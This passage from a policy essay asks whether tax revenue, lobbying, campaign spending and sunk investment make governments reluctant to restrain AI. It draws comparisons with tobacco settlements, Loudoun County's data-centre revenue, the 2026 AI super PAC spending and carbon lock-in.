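So revenue did lead governments to help a company they had recently accused of fraud. But they acted as creditors who wanted Philip Morris to stay solvent, and they didn't ask for weaker health warnings or lower cigarette taxes. They also threatened to sue if the company missed the payment, according to California Healthline's *States File Brief To Lower Philip Morris’ Appeals Bond in Illinois Decision*. California stood to lose the most, $330.7 million, but didn't sign the brief, so the sums at stake didn't determine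 which states signed.

### Why smoking fell anyway

About 42% of American adults smoked in 1965, and about 11% did in 2023. Tobacco revenue did not prevent this decline and may have contributed to it, because a higher tax can raise more money even if people buy fewer cigarettes.

Suppose a pack costs $8, including $2 of tax, and smokers in a state buy 100 million packs a year, which brings in $200 million. The state adds another dollar of tax, and the price rises by 12.5%. Economists usually find that a 10% price rise cuts cigarette sales by about 4%, so sales fall by 5%, to 95 million packs. At $3 a pack, the state now collects $285 million. More generally, a small tax increase raises revenue as long as

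(percentage fall in sales per 1% rise in price) × (tax as a share of the price) < 1

In the example this is 0.4 × 0.25, or 0.1, so the state could keep raising the tax for a long time before its revenue fell. In practice, smuggling usually sets the limit.

A ban on advertising or on smoking in offices also cuts sales, but it raises no revenue. A government that depends on tobacco money should therefore prefer taxes to bans. American governments eventually adopted both, though the bans took decades. Large studies linked smoking to lung cancer in 1950, and the Surgeon General, the federal government's leading public health official, endorsed that finding in 1964. Warning labels appeared in 1966, and a ban on cigarette advertisements on television and radio took effect in 1971. The Food and Drug Administration did not gain full authority over cigarettes until 2009.

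The courts acted even more slowly. Smokers began suing in the 1950s and lost almost every case for forty years, partly because juries thought the plaintiffs had chosen to smoke. The states had a better claim, since the taxpayers who paid the Medicaid bills hadn't chosen to smoke, and by the 1990s the companies' own documents showed how much they had known about the dangers. The states also needed medical evidence to show how much of their hospital spending was due to cigarettes.

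### Governments that own the tobacco company

China's government owns its cigarette industry outright, and the state monopoly that sells the cigarettes also regulates them. In 2024 the monopoly contributed about 1.5 trillion yuan to public finances, equal to roughly 7% of the government's general revenue. Nearly one adult in four smokes. China joined the World Health Organization's tobacco treaty in 2005, but twenty years later it still had no national law against smoking indoors.

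Japan is in between. By law the state must own more than a third of Japan Tobacco, and the finance ministry holds the shares. Tobacco taxes bring in about 2 trillion yen a year, between 1% and 2% of all Japanese tax revenue, and dividends add a little more. When Japan restricted indoor smoking in 2018, it exempted many small restaurants and bars. Yet cigarette sales have fallen by more than two thirds since the mid-1990s, while repeated tax increases, and later taxes on heated tobacco, kept revenue fairly steady.

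American states collect about $25 billion a year from tobacco taxes and the settlement, less than 2% of their tax revenue. Japan's share is similar, but many American states have stricter indoor smoking rules than Japan does. Government ownership of tobacco companies may therefore matter more than revenue, perhaps because it puts the industry's defenders inside the government. This comparison can't prove that, since it covers only three countries and their politics are very different.

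### California's income tax

No government gets 7% of its revenue from AI alone, as far as public accounts show, but California's budget has come to depend heavily on the AI boom. The state taxes profits from selling shares as ordinary income, at high rates for the rich, so it collects more when AI pushes up share prices and residents sell.

According to California's *Revenue Estimates* of May 2026, residents' capital gains more than doubled, from $131 billion in 2023 to $287 billion in 2025. Only 2021 had been higher. Forecasters raised expected revenue over three budget years by $16.8 billion, almost entirely because of share prices. They had not yet included any windfall from SpaceX, Anthropic or OpenAI selling shares to the public.

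Technology companies also pay many of their employees partly in shares, which California taxes as wages. According to the state's Legislative Analyst's Office, these shares account for about 10% of the income tax that employers withhold from pay, or roughly $10 billion a year.

In June 2026, California Governor Gavin Newsom signed a budget that relied on revenue from the AI boom to delay big cuts to health care, according to *Becerra faces $2 billion budget deficit as potential AI bust looms* (Yu, 2026). California has not sold bonds against AI revenue the way other states did against tobacco payments, but committing that revenue to services has a similar effect, because people will lose those services if the revenue stops.

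In November the California Legislative Analyst's Office said in *The 2027-28 Budget* (2026) that the boom appeared to be a speculative bubble. It expects a deficit of $15 billion in 2028–29 even if share prices merely slow down, and $35 billion if they crash during 2027. A crash would therefore cost the state about $20 billion a year more than a slowdown would. That is equal to 13% of the $152 billion in personal income tax the office had estimated for 2025–26 in *The 2026-27 Budget* (2026). California would need large cuts or tax increases, because its reserves could not cover the gap.

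California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a strict AI safety bill, SB 1047, in 2024, then signed a milder one, SB 53, in 2025, when capital gains, which the state taxes, were much higher. This is weak evidence against the idea that governments go easier on an industry as it brings in more revenue, since SB 53 was unlikely to hurt any company's share price.

Federal limits on AI may also threaten California's revenue more than the state's own laws do. A federal cap on frontier training could reduce that revenue by pushing down technology share prices, whatever the state itself had decided. California's members of Congress therefore have a budgetary reason to oppose such a cap, even if they support state rules on transparency.

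### What Washington earns

The federal government has taken a direct financial interest in a few chip companies. In August 2025 it acquired about 10% of Intel for $8.9 billion, mostly using money that Congress had already set aside as subsidies. The same month it agreed to take 15% of Nvidia's and AMD's revenue from certain chips sold to China, and in December it set its share of Nvidia's H200 sales there at 25%. If Nvidia sold $10 billion of H200s to China in a year, the government would receive $2.5 billion, or about 0.05% of federal revenue.

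That is too little to matter much to the federal budget, but the arrangement gives Washington an incentive that a cigarette tax does not. The government, which had previously banned the H200 sales, earns nothing from a ban and more from each extra chip it allows.

Washington's ordinary taxes matter far more, and a slowdown would at first increase what it collects from corporate tax. Since 2025 companies have been able to deduct the full cost of new equipment in the year they buy it. A hyperscaler that spends $10 billion on servers can lower its taxable profit by $10 billion, which at the 21% corporate rate saves it $2.1 billion that year. It pays more in later years, when it has no deductions left for those servers. If it cancelled the order, the Treasury would collect more from it at first, but a fall in share prices and wages could easily cost the Treasury more than it gained.

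### The taxes that states give up

States often give up some tax revenue to attract data centres. More than 30 exempt data centre equipment from sales tax. Virginia originally expected its exemption to cost about $1.54 million a year, but in fiscal 2025 it cost about $1.6 billion, about a thousand times as much, according to the Loudoun County Democratic Committee's *Statement of Support for Eliminating Tax Exemptions for Data Center Equipment*.

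Virginia would not have collected all of this revenue without the exemption. In 2019 the legislature's auditors estimated that 90% of the investment would have gone elsewhere. If they were right and the figure still holds, the state actually lost about $160 million. But the investment would usually have gone to another American state, so for the country as a whole, the exemptions mostly reward companies for building what they would have built anyway.

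In 2026 Virginia's lawmakers kept the exemption but added a tax of 1.1 cents on each kilowatt-hour that data centres use, Burke Connection reports in *$207B Virginia Budget with Landmark Data Center Tax*. A data centre that draws 100 megawatts all year would pay about $9.6 million. The state expects the tax to raise up to $600 million a year, a little over a third of what it gives up through the exemption.

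Like a cigarette tax, this discourages use slightly and raises money from the use that remains. It also makes more places dependent on the industry. Some of the revenue will go to transit systems and budget shortfalls in Arlington, Alexandria and Fairfax, so places with few data centres of their own will stand to lose revenue if the industry shrinks.

### Loudoun County

Loudoun County, near Washington, is probably the best place to see what happens when a government becomes dependent on data centres. It has 245 of them built or under construction. In its 2027 budget, the county expects $1.3 billion from them, or 40% of all revenue, according to ServerNews' *Округ Лаудон в «Аллее дата-центров» ввёл годовой мораторий на подачу заявок* (2026). That is a far larger share of revenue than China gets from tobacco.

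Most of the money seems to come from the computers. The Loudoun Coalition's *FY 2027 Budget Overview* (2026) shows that the county charges $4.15 a year per $100 of equipment but only 80.5 cents per $100 of land and buildings. *Data Centers Provide Property Tax Relief for Homeowners*, on the blog Bacon's Rebellion, puts the value of the county's data centre land and buildings at $41 billion in 2024. At the current rate they would yield about $330 million, a quarter of the total.

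Since computers lose value quickly, the county's revenue depends on companies replacing them. Data Center Dynamics reports in *Virginia's Loudoun County considers revenue stabilization fund* that Loudoun overestimated its revenue one year because upgrades were slower than expected. A national measure that cut orders for new chips would therefore reduce Loudoun's revenue within a few years. A local ban on new buildings would reduce it less, because owners could keep filling existing buildings with newer, more expensive machines.

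For about 25 years, developers could build data centres almost anywhere Loudoun County allowed offices, without asking the elected board of supervisors. On 18 March 2025, the board voted 7–2 to require public hearings and its own approval for new projects (Janney, 2025, *Loudoun County supervisors shake up data center regulations*).

The month before the vote, the county administrator told the supervisors that the data center industry supplied 38% of general fund revenue, and credited it with making large tax cuts possible. Northcott reports in *Loudoun Board of Supervisors passes data center zoning amendments* that a representative of the local chamber of commerce reminded them that Loudoun was about to have the lowest property tax rate in Northern Virginia. Caleb Kershner, one of the two supervisors who voted no, predicted that the industry would eventually leave.

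Residents complained about noise, ugly buildings, data centres next to their homes and the strain on the electricity grid. Phyllis Randall, who chairs the board, said that she used to win them over by explaining how much the industry lowered their taxes, but that some now told her, "I will pay more. Stop building these."

Randall's account suggests that additional tax revenue wins less goodwill as the total grows. The first data centres paid for schools and tax cuts that people noticed. By 2025, many residents valued a quiet street more than another tax cut. If this pattern is common, a government might protect an industry most strongly while the revenue is new, and the entrenchment feedback would weaken as voters became richer.

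However, the board gave up very little of the money it already had. About 46 million square feet of data centres already built or permitted went on paying tax. In a separate 5–4 vote, the supervisors let 24 applications proceed under the old rules because they had been filed by 12 February 2025 and the buildings were more than 500 feet from homes. The supervisors may have wanted to protect revenue, but they may equally have wanted to be fair to companies that had already spent money, or to avoid lawsuits.

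The county has since gone further. In September 2026 the board put off a decision on a proposal to stop 23 of the older projects (Fitzgerald and Yurrita, 2026, *Loudoun County delays vote on proposal*). In October Amazon abandoned a project that residents and officials had fought (Alnwick, 2026, *Amazon drops plans for data centers on former George Washington University campus*). On 17 November the supervisors voted seven to one, with one abstention, to stop taking applications for data centres and electrical substations. They backdated the pause to 15 September and plan to keep it for a year while they finish new rules on matters such as siting, noise and building heights.

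Dependence on an industry can give a government a reason to limit it. At the hearing in March 2025, some speakers worried that the county's economy was not diverse enough. The county's budget managers have considered setting aside more than $70 million to guard against a sudden drop in data centre revenue. A treasurer who already gets 40% of the budget from one industry might reasonably prefer that the industry not grow further.

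Loudoun shows that a government can restrain an industry that funds much of its budget, at least when the restraint applies to growth and local voters feel the harm. It is a poor guide to whether governments would slow frontier training, because the supervisors were deciding where to put data centers, and a company they turned away could build elsewhere unless that place had also paused development. Venable's *Data Center Moratoria Spread Across the DMV* (2026) lists such pauses in several Maryland counties.

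### What carries over from tobacco

Loudoun and California depend on AI as some states depended on the tobacco settlement. Both get much of the money from a few companies and have promised to spend it. Loudoun's 2027 budget adds 234 staff positions and $105 million for schools. If AI companies ran into financial trouble, these governments might well ask a court or Congress to treat them leniently, as the attorneys general did for Philip Morris.

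AI taxes are less likely than cigarette taxes to both raise revenue and reduce harm. A cigarette tax does both because smokers are addicted and most keep buying. But a data centre can go to the next county. If a county raised its equipment tax by 10% and lost 15% of the equipment, its revenue would fall by 6.5%. In 2025, Loudoun's neighbour Prince William could expect another $18 million from raising its rate from $3.70 to $4.15 (InsideNoVa, *Prince William supervisors near final approval for tax hike on data centers*, 2025), but that increase only brought it level with Loudoun. A national tax would be much harder to avoid.

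A tax per pack also roughly tracks harm, since every pack does similar damage. Electricity and servers are poor measures of how dangerous AI is. Virginia's tax is the same whether a data centre uses its power to sort photographs or to train a model that can attack computer networks. It may compensate residents for noise and strain on the grid, but it gives a developer little reason to train safer models. A tax on the computing power used for frontier training would track the danger more closely, though better algorithms would weaken it as they weaken a fixed cap.

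The medical evidence may be the hardest part of the tobacco case to reproduce for AI. Doctors could compare deaths among smokers and non-smokers, and the states could then seek payment from the companies. People harmed when AI exposes private data or helps a criminal can sue in much the same way, but a catastrophe that has not yet happened has no victims to bring a case. The evidence against tobacco stayed useful for the 34 years between the Surgeon General's report and the settlement because cigarettes hardly changed. AI companies replace their best models every few months, so if a court took even three years to establish what one model had done, nobody would still be using that model when it ruled.

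## Lobbying and campaign money

Officials who fear for jobs or tax revenue may protect an industry without being lobbied. Most industries also hire lobbyists and pay for election advertising, and a larger industry can afford more of both. This spending won't necessarily stop a government from slowing AI, because voters can ignore advertisements and some AI companies spend money in favour of regulation.

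### Why a few companies can outweigh millions of voters

The economist Mancur Olson explained in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) why small groups often beat large ones. Suppose an AI safety rule would cost five companies $1 billion each and be worth $50 to each of 300 million people. The rule looks worthwhile, since the public would gain $15 billion and the companies would lose $5 billion. But if a $20 million campaign had a one-in-ten chance of blocking the rule, a single company could expect to save $100 million by paying for it, even if the other four paid nothing. A citizen has only $50 at stake, and her letter to Congress would hardly change the odds, so she and most other citizens reasonably leave the work to others.

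As the AI industry grows, companies have more reason to pay for lobbying. If a rule would cost each of them $2 billion instead of $1 billion, the same campaign against it is worth twice as much to them. This probably matters more than whether they can afford the campaign, since $20 million is a trivial sum for a hyperscaler.

The economist George Stigler argued in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) that industries often want to be regulated, because rules can keep out competitors. To test this, he studied the weight limits that American states set for trucks. These limits protected the railways, and they were looser in states where farmers owned many trucks and where trucks threatened the railways less. Stigler's theory predicts that some AI companies will ask for rules and will prefer ones that hurt their rivals more than themselves.

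Olson and Stigler don't explain why business sometimes loses badly. The political scientist Pepper Culpepper addressed this in *Quiet Politics and Business Power* (2011), a study of the rules on corporate takeovers in France, Germany, the Netherlands and Japan. Managers usually got the rules they wanted, because few voters followed the subject and politicians relied on the managers' expertise. Managers had much less control over the debate on executive pay, an issue that angered voters. A politician gains votes by defying business only if voters notice. If Culpepper is right, AI companies should do well in arguments over technical definitions and badly on issues that get wide news coverage.

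### Lobbying in Washington

*Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying* (2026) reports that the largest technology and AI companies spent more than $100 million on lobbying in 2025, passing that figure for the first time. Meta spent $26.3 million, more than any other company in any industry.

In 2026, federal lobbying spending grew fastest among the developers of frontier models. Anthropic nearly tripled its spending in the first half of the year, to $3.5 million, and OpenAI nearly doubled its own, to $2.2 million, according to Financial Times figures in digi.no's *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet*. *OpenAI and Anthropic now out-lobby Nvidia in Washington* (Stan, 2026) reported that Anthropic alone outspent Nvidia in the second quarter.

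The older companies' lobbying has not grown as fast as their investment. Google and Microsoft spent about as much in the first half of 2026 as they had in earlier years. Meta averaged $6.6 million a quarter in 2025. It spent $7.1 million in the first quarter of 2026, according to Tech Oversight (2026), a group critical of the industry. In the third quarter it spent $5.9 million, which Gold (2026), in *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust*, found was still the most of any big technology company. These totals cover every subject a company lobbies on, including privacy and children's safety, so AI may have taken a growing share of them. But if political effort simply rose with the size of an industry, lobbying should have risen much more during a boom that brought hyperscalers' capital spending to about $646 billion in 2026.

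The figures also mix lobbying for and against regulation. Anthropic wants binding tests for frontier models, so at least part of the growth in AI lobbying is money spent supporting rules that could slow AI development.

### The donors

The AI industry's election spending is newer than its lobbying. Most of it goes through super PACs, committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections as long as they don't coordinate with candidates. The AI super PACs copied the cryptocurrency industry's Fairshake, which spent heavily in 2024 to reward friendly candidates in both parties and punish hostile ones.

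The biggest AI political network, Leading the Future, launched in August 2025. It wants light regulation and a single national rulebook that overrides state laws, and it has one arm for Democrats and another for Republicans. In April 2026, it announced that it and its affiliates had raised more than $140 million, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026). Federal filings show $80.8 million, as compiled in Citation Needed's *Leading the Future*, part of a tracker run by the writer Molly White. Some of the difference may be pledges, or money given to an affiliated non-profit that does not have to name its donors.

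Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who founded the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, gave $25 million each. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna together gave another $25 million. These four people supplied about 93% of the reported total, which is consistent with Olson's argument that small groups organize more easily than large ones.

Meta set up its own committees, mainly to fight AI bills in the states. Axios' *The AI influence network's power players* (2026) reported $45 million for one of them and $65 million for two more. These sums may overlap, because another tracker, *The AI Industry's Bid to Buy the 2026 Elections*, lists $45 million for the first committee and $20 million for a Californian one, a total of $65 million. By late June, Meta's committees had spent only $1.9 million, and the two with the most money were dormant.

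Public First, the main network in favour of stricter rules, also depends on a few donors from the industry. Anthropic gave $20 million to the network's parent, the non-profit Public First Action. Anthropic's employees gave more than $3 million to the network's super PACs, including $1 million from Amodei, according to Citation Needed's *Public First*. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Anthropic stipulated that its own donation could not be used on elections. The condition may make little practical difference, because the non-profit can use Anthropic's money to fund its other work and spend more of its other donors' money on candidates.

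As Olson would also have expected, the millions of people who might benefit from slower AI didn't pay for the campaign for slowing it down. Much of the known money came from an AI company and its staff.

### The 2026 primaries and midterms

Stan (2026) reports in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* that AI committees on both sides spent $79 million on 68 seats in Congress. Alex Bores, a candidate in a Democratic primary in Manhattan, had co-written New York's RAISE Act, a safety law for developers of frontier models. Leading the Future spent $8.2 million against him and Public First spent $13.2 million for him, together about two fifths of what the two networks spent on primaries.

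Bores lost in June, although his side had spent more. The winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety, so Bores's defeat still left Leading the Future with a critic in Congress. Nobody could tell how much the group's advertisements had contributed to the result. Transformer's *Both sides claim the lead in AI’s high-stakes midterm race* reported that earlier in the race each side had shared a poll suggesting its own advertisements were working, and that the two polls had starkly different results.

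Results in the other primaries were mixed. Leading the Future spent $1.4 million on Jesse Jackson Jr. in Illinois, who lost, and $1.1 million on Melissa Bean in a nearby district, who won. Valerie Foushee, whom Public First backed, won in North Carolina, according to Transformer. In Utah, the Republican Doug Fiefia won a state senate race in June after publicly attacking AI super PACs, according to Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026).

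The advertisements often had little to do with AI. Koltai (2026), in *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs*, describes one that praised a Democrat in Utah for having "fought back against MAGA", Trump's movement, and another that called a Republican in Texas a "MAGA warrior". Such advertisements are a sensible use of money if voters dislike the donors' cause. But a new member of Congress who wins this way learns nothing from the victory about what voters want done with AI.

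By the autumn the committees had become cautious. Sledge calculated in late October that only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. The most Leading the Future spent on a candidate in such a race was $4.8 million, for Darline Graham, the Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina. She lost to the Democrat, Annie Andrews, who had called her "Data Center Darline". Most Republicans backed by either network in the closest races also lost, and Leading the Future finished with just over $20 million unspent. Altman had said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

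A committee can still report an impressive win rate, because it chooses where to spend. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) found that Fairshake, a crypto committee, won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favourite but only 10 of the 18 that were competitive. That is 91% overall and 56% in the races where money could have changed the result. White says AI committees also won easy races and lost bets on close ones. White's *Election results* shows that crypto and AI spending together succeeded in the primaries for 80 of 88 seats, but 28% of the dollars backed the losing side, because the larger bets failed more often.

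The losses are also hard to interpret. Democrats won control of Congress in November, and a Republican can lose in such a year even with good advertising. Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, credits anger over data centres with part of the Democrats' success, which would make the industry's unpopularity one cause of the swing. But wins and losses alone don't show how much AI mattered compared with everything else voters were angry about.

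Win rates also leave out two things the donors may have been buying. Money spent on a candidate who is sure to win may earn that candidate's gratitude when a bill comes up. And a state legislator who saw $8.2 million spent on advertisements against Bores may decide not to write a bill like his, even though Bores's defeat probably had other causes. Filings don't show either effect, so the best place to look for them is in what legislatures did.

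### The attempt to override state laws

American states have passed most of the country's binding rules on AI, so a federal law that barred state rules without replacing them would remove many existing restraints at once. The industry came close to getting such a law in 2025.

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill containing a ten-year ban on enforcing most state AI laws. The ban took up about two of the bill's roughly thousand pages, and Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Republican who had voted for the bill, said afterwards that she hadn't known it was there. State attorneys general, governors and child-safety groups then campaigned against the ban. The Senate's version tied it to broadband subsidies, and the ban's supporters offered to shorten it to five years. Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, who wanted to protect her state's musicians from AI imitations, accepted this compromise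 and then abandoned it. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban.

This is close to what Culpepper's theory predicts. The provision passed while few people knew about it and failed once more people did. The margin overstates the opposition, since Ted Cruz, the ban's leading supporter in the Senate, voted to remove it when it was clearly going to lose. Some senators were also defending states' right to make their own laws, and might have done so whatever industry was involved.

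The Brennan Center (2025) noted that by October the ban's supporters had signalled plans for a new version. In November Trump called for a single federal standard in the same "Growth Engine" post in which he attacked the states. Republican leaders tried to attach a ban to the annual defence bill, but that attempt also failed. On 11 December 2025 Trump instead signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws, the Commerce Department to list the laws it considered burdensome, and his advisers to draft a bill for Congress. The order also threatened to withhold some broadband money from states with laws on the list.

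An executive order suited the industry because no member of Congress had to vote for it. But a president can't void a state law without Congress or the courts, so the order worked mainly as a threat. Several states ignored it. New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act that same month, and Illinois passed a transparency law, SB 315, in early 2026. Amodei wrote in June that Anthropic had supported the Illinois law. In Utah the White House pressed Fiefia to drop an AI transparency bill. He used the dispute in his campaign and promised to keep working on AI policy in the state senate.

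The New York law shows that companies can also win changes that attract far less attention than the Senate's vote did. The bill the legislature passed in June 2025 allowed fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Before Hochul signed it, she and the legislature's leaders agreed to cut these to $1 million and $3 million and to bring the text closer to California's SB 53. Technology companies had lobbied for a weaker law, though Hochul may also have wanted developers to face similar rules in both states.

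CNBC (2026) reported in July that AI companies hoped their campaign money would influence the bills being drafted in Congress. At the November election, Leading the Future was still asking for a national law that would override state laws. By December, supporters of such a law had a few weeks left in the old Congress before a new one began under Democratic control. Democrats might agree to override state laws in return for strict federal ones, which is closer to what Anthropic wants than to what Andreessen and Horowitz spent money to get.

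### Spending as a sign of weakness

Leading the Future launched the month after the industry lost in the Senate by 99 to 1, which suggests that companies spend most when they expect to lose. If so, political spending is a poor measure of their strength. Tech Oversight argues that companies confident of public support would not spend $200,000 a day on lobbyists. POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026) found that this spending jumped in the third quarter of 2026, just as both parties were becoming more critical and new regulation looked more likely.

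If this is right, lobbying spending and regulation will rise together even if the spending works. A researcher who compared states would find more lobbying where AI bills were stricter, and could wrongly conclude that lobbying was useless. To learn what lobbying achieves, the researcher would have to compare states with equally angry voters but different amounts of lobbying.

The objection explains the timing of the money but doesn't make the money harmless. A small industry facing the same threat of regulation could not have raised $80 million from three households and a few friends. In the autumn of 2026, when that threat was greatest, lobbying rose but the election committees left millions unspent. The threat alone doesn't explain that difference. The most likely reason is that a well-publicised donation had become a liability for the candidate who received it, whereas few voters read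 lobbying reports.

A lack of money therefore does not limit the industry's influence. The $79 million that AI committees spent on Congress was about 0.01% of the hyperscalers' capital spending in 2026. A hundred times as much would still have been only about 1%, but in South Carolina the extra money might only have given Andrews more to campaign on. As AI companies grow, they can spend more on politics, but the extra money will probably have less and less effect on issues voters care about. It should have more effect on thresholds, fines and definitions, where changing a few words can decide whether a law slows anyone down.

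### Who would gain from a slowdown

AI companies disagreed in September 2026 about whether to slow development, so the industry may not use its strength as a bloc to oppose limits. Altman and Elon Musk backed Amodei's call for a coordinated slowdown, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind wrote that it pointed towards the right path. Jensen Huang of Nvidia told a conference the same week to "run as fast as you can", according to Guardian reporting quoted in Slashdot's *Anthropic Commits to Independent AI Evaluators, Wants Slower Development* (2026). Sacks said Amodei's call smacked of "regulatory capture".

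A slowdown would probably reduce Nvidia's chip orders, so Huang would have the same reason to oppose it whether or not AI was dangerous, and his opposition is little evidence about the danger. Venture capitalists such as Andreessen, Horowitz and Sacks often own shares in many young companies, which are hurt most by a fixed cost of regulation. If testing a model costs $20 million, that is 0.04% of revenue for a developer with $50 billion in revenue and 20% for one with $100 million.

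Sacks's charge also rests on that difference, since Stigler would expect the biggest developers to welcome such a cost. The leading developers could also gain from an agreement to slow down together. Each spends billions on its next model partly because the others do, and an agreement would let all of them save money without losing customers to one another. Companies would need the kind of antitrust exemption that Amodei requested to form a cartel. The investor Michael Burry added that warnings about danger serve as hype before a company sells shares to the public. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) notes that OpenAI and Anthropic, each worth close to $1 trillion, were both preparing to do so.

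But whether the leaders would gain depends on the kind of slowdown. Limiting how fast each company may improve would preserve their lead, while capping how capable any model may be would destroy it, because Meta and other companies could catch up while the leaders waited. Amodei asked mainly for limits on pace, which suit Anthropic better. However, SB 53, which Anthropic supported, applies its heaviest duties only to developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue, and a law meant to keep out small competitors would be unlikely to exempt them from those duties. The binding tests Amodei proposed in June would also let the government withdraw Anthropic's best model. A company about to sell shares would not normally volunteer for that risk unless it expected the government to reject the proposal.

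Because Trump refused, the companies gave up little by making the call, and Burry's suspicion is hard to disprove. Better evidence would be a large sacrifice that a company made whether or not its competitors followed. Anthropic's $20 million donation and its decision to admit outside evaluators are some evidence of this kind, but both are small sacrifices compared with pausing its own training, which it has not done.

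The companies could use Olson's theory to defend themselves against Sacks, who had told them to slow down without asking permission. A developer that slows down alone is the only one to lose customers, while everyone shares the small gain in safety, so even a sincere company would prefer a rule that also binds its competitors. But a company hoping to protect its lead would ask for the same rule, so the request alone isn't enough to tell whether a company is sincere.

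The split matters more to the politics of slowing AI than the motives behind it. Legislators are used to hearing an industry's experts agree that a rule is unworkable. When the heads of several leading developers ask for restraint, a senator who wants to regulate can quote them against Nvidia. This advantage is limited because the companies are also divided internally. Altman endorsed a slowdown, but OpenAI's president remains among the biggest donors to a network that fights stricter rules. The two positions are compatible if OpenAI wants one national rule and no state rules, but until a national rule exists, the donations work against state rules, the only binding ones.

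## Fossil fuels: how sunk investment resists change

An industry could be hard to restrain because of what it has already built, even if it never lobbied. Once a country has power stations, laws that suit them and people who know how to run them, changing course becomes costly. This is known as lock-in. The best-studied example is the world's reliance on coal, oil and gas, which governments have struggled to reduce despite decades of evidence of the harm. If AI follows the same pattern, every year of construction will make it harder to slow.

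### How carbon lock-in works

By the 1990s many cleaner technologies seemed to save money as well as fuel, yet companies and governments were slow to adopt them. *Understanding carbon lock-in* (Unruh, 2000) attributes this to technologies and institutions developing together. One of its main examples is the car. In 1885 the petrol engine seemed the least promising replacement for the horse because it was noisier and more dangerous than steam or electric motors. But petrol was a cheap by-product of making kerosene, and luck also helped. For instance, a petrol car won a race in 1895, which led the carmaker Olds to switch to petrol.

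As sales grew, factories spread their fixed costs over more cars, engineers gained experience, and buyers became confident that cars would last. Each new road and filling station made a car more useful. Makers of cement, rubber and paving bricks lobbied alongside motorists' clubs for more roads, and universities set up departments of automobile engineering. Companies also reinvested their profits in the same technology. American companies funded nearly 90% of their investment between 1952 and 1995 from their own earnings, and a successful company tends to spend its earnings on what it already does well.

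Some of this applies to AI. Hyperscalers have paid for much of their construction out of profits, and every program written for Nvidia's chips makes those chips harder to replace. But Unruh describes lock-in as persistent but not permanent. Unruh (2002) later argued that countries might need a push from outside the system to escape it.

*Carbon Lock-In* (Seto, Davis and colleagues, 2016) distinguishes three kinds of lock-in: equipment, institutions and behaviour. Equipment resists change because its owner has already paid for it. Suppose a coal power station spends $40 on fuel and upkeep for each megawatt-hour of electricity. A new wind farm has to cover its construction as well, so it can't displace the coal station until its total cost falls below $40, even if a new coal station would need $80 to cover its own costs. Emissions therefore depend heavily on how long equipment stays in use.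 One estimate cited in the paper is that the world's existing power stations will emit 98 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide if each runs for 20 years, and 307 billion if each runs for 40.

Institutional lock-in is more deliberate. Companies that benefit from a subsidy or a rule try to make it hard to repeal, and they use the money it brings them to defend it. Behavioural lock-in comes from habits and social norms, such as driving to work from a suburb that has no trains. Each kind of lock-in strengthens the others, so a government that scraps a subsidy may still face millions of voters who need their cars.

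When a government closes a power station early, any building costs the owner has not yet recovered become a stranded investment. The income the owner expected beyond those costs is stranded profit. A cap on frontier AI training would mostly strand profit, because companies could still use the chips they already had.

### Why the owners of doomed assets fight hardest

Colgan, Green and Hale argue in *Asset Revaluation and the Existential Politics of Climate Change* that climate politics centres on a contest between two groups of owners. One group owns things that cause warming, such as oil fields, and the other owns things that warming damages, such as houses on the coast. The theory assumes that each group's structural and instrumental power grow with the value of what it owns.

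An ordinary tax costs an owner some income, but a policy that makes an oil field worthless takes the owner's whole fortune and the influence that came with it. Owners will fight hardest when the asset has no other use. A bank can sell its oil shares quickly, whereas Saudi Arabia could not leave the oil business without a huge loss. A coal miner who retrains for the solar industry may likewise have to accept lower pay. Selling a mine doesn't end the opposition, because the buyer then has the same reason to defend it.

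Whole towns can be in this position. In Bełchatów, Poland, the company that runs the coal mine and power stations employs 8,000 people, and most of the city's other residents depend on it indirectly. The city's logo is an "on" button. If the mine and power stations closed, people there would lose a way of life as well as their wages, which helps explain why arguments about compensation don't always persuade them.

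The same theory explains how such owners can lose. Once a policy has reduced the value of their assets, they have less money and importance to help them fight the next one. Meanwhile, the people harmed by warming begin to notice the damage. In 2017 investors with $22 trillion in assets asked the G20 governments to keep supporting the Paris climate agreement. Makers of wind turbines and solar panels also gain from each restriction on coal. But this shift has been slow. In a later book, *Existential Politics*, Green still finds the owners of green assets fewer and politically weaker than the owners of fossil fuels.

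Countries with valuable fossil fuel assets don't always resist climate policy. Norway is rich in oil but relatively friendly to climate policy, partly because it has moved much of its oil wealth into a fund that can invest in anything.

### What lobbying did to the Waxman–Markey bill

The United States came close to limiting its greenhouse gas emissions in 2009, when the House of Representatives passed the Waxman–Markey bill. The bill would have capped national emissions and let companies trade permits to pollute. Companies spent more than $700 million lobbying on it, about 14% of all American lobbying spending in 2009 and 2010, and the bill never passed the Senate.

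The economists Kyle Meng and Ashwin Rode estimated in 2019 how much the lobbying had mattered. They first needed to work out which companies would have gained or lost from the bill, without relying on what the companies had said. Meng explains in *Political lobbying and climate policy* that they used a betting market on whether the bill would pass. Suppose an oil company's shares fall by 0.5% compared with the rest of the market when the odds rise from 40% to 50%. That rise is a tenth of the way from no chance to certainty, so certain passage would cost the company about 5% of its value.

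Meng and Rode compared these gains and losses with what each company had spent on lobbying, and found that companies spent more when they had more at stake. Using a model in which each company lobbies in its own interest, they concluded that lobbying lowered the bill's chance of becoming law from 55% to 42%, according to EPIC's *Waxman–Markey Lobbying Spending and Change in Firm Value*. The winners, which included General Electric, had outspent the losers, but the losers' money had more effect.

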